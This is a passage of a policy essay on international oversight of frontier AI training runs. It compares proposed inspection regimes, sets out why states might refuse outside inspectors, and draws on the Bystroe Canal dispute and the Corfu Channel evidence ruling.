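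Other proposals are stricter. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites), and four would require an authority's approval before training. An agency for the Prevention Articles could work with less power. It would need to read the assessment, question the developer and publish an opinion within a few weeks, as the Espoo experts were supposed to do.

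### Why a state might refuse

A State of origin could have serious reasons to keep outsiders away. It may regard a frontier model as a military asset, and an inspector who can read the training code can also steal it. Its government answers to its own voters, who would lose out from a delay. The Articles recognize that states are free to develop their economies and that the activities covered are usually important to the State of origin.

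The state that made the decision may also distrust the motives of the state that complains. The Bystroe Canal gave ships an alternative to two routes through Romania, so Ukraine had grounds to suspect that Romania was protecting its trade as well as its wildlife. A country that is falling behind a rival in AI would have an even stronger motive to find the rival's next training run dangerous, and a country with no AI industry could demand inspections without having to accept any itself.

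These are good arguments against a veto and against letting a rival's officials into the building. They are weaker against an inquiry by experts from third countries who read the files on the developer's premises, take nothing away and must finish by a fixed date. The run could continue during the inquiry unless the experts found an urgent danger. Some risk of leaks would remain, though developers have already accepted a similar risk by admitting assessors they chose themselves.

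Refusing to share evidence can also make it easier for another state to prove its case in court. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice noted that a victim may be unable to get direct proof when another state has exclusive control of the territory, so it allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. If a model trained in B later closed A's hospitals, and B had refused every request to look at the evidence, A could ask a court to let it rely on inference and circumstantial evidence too.
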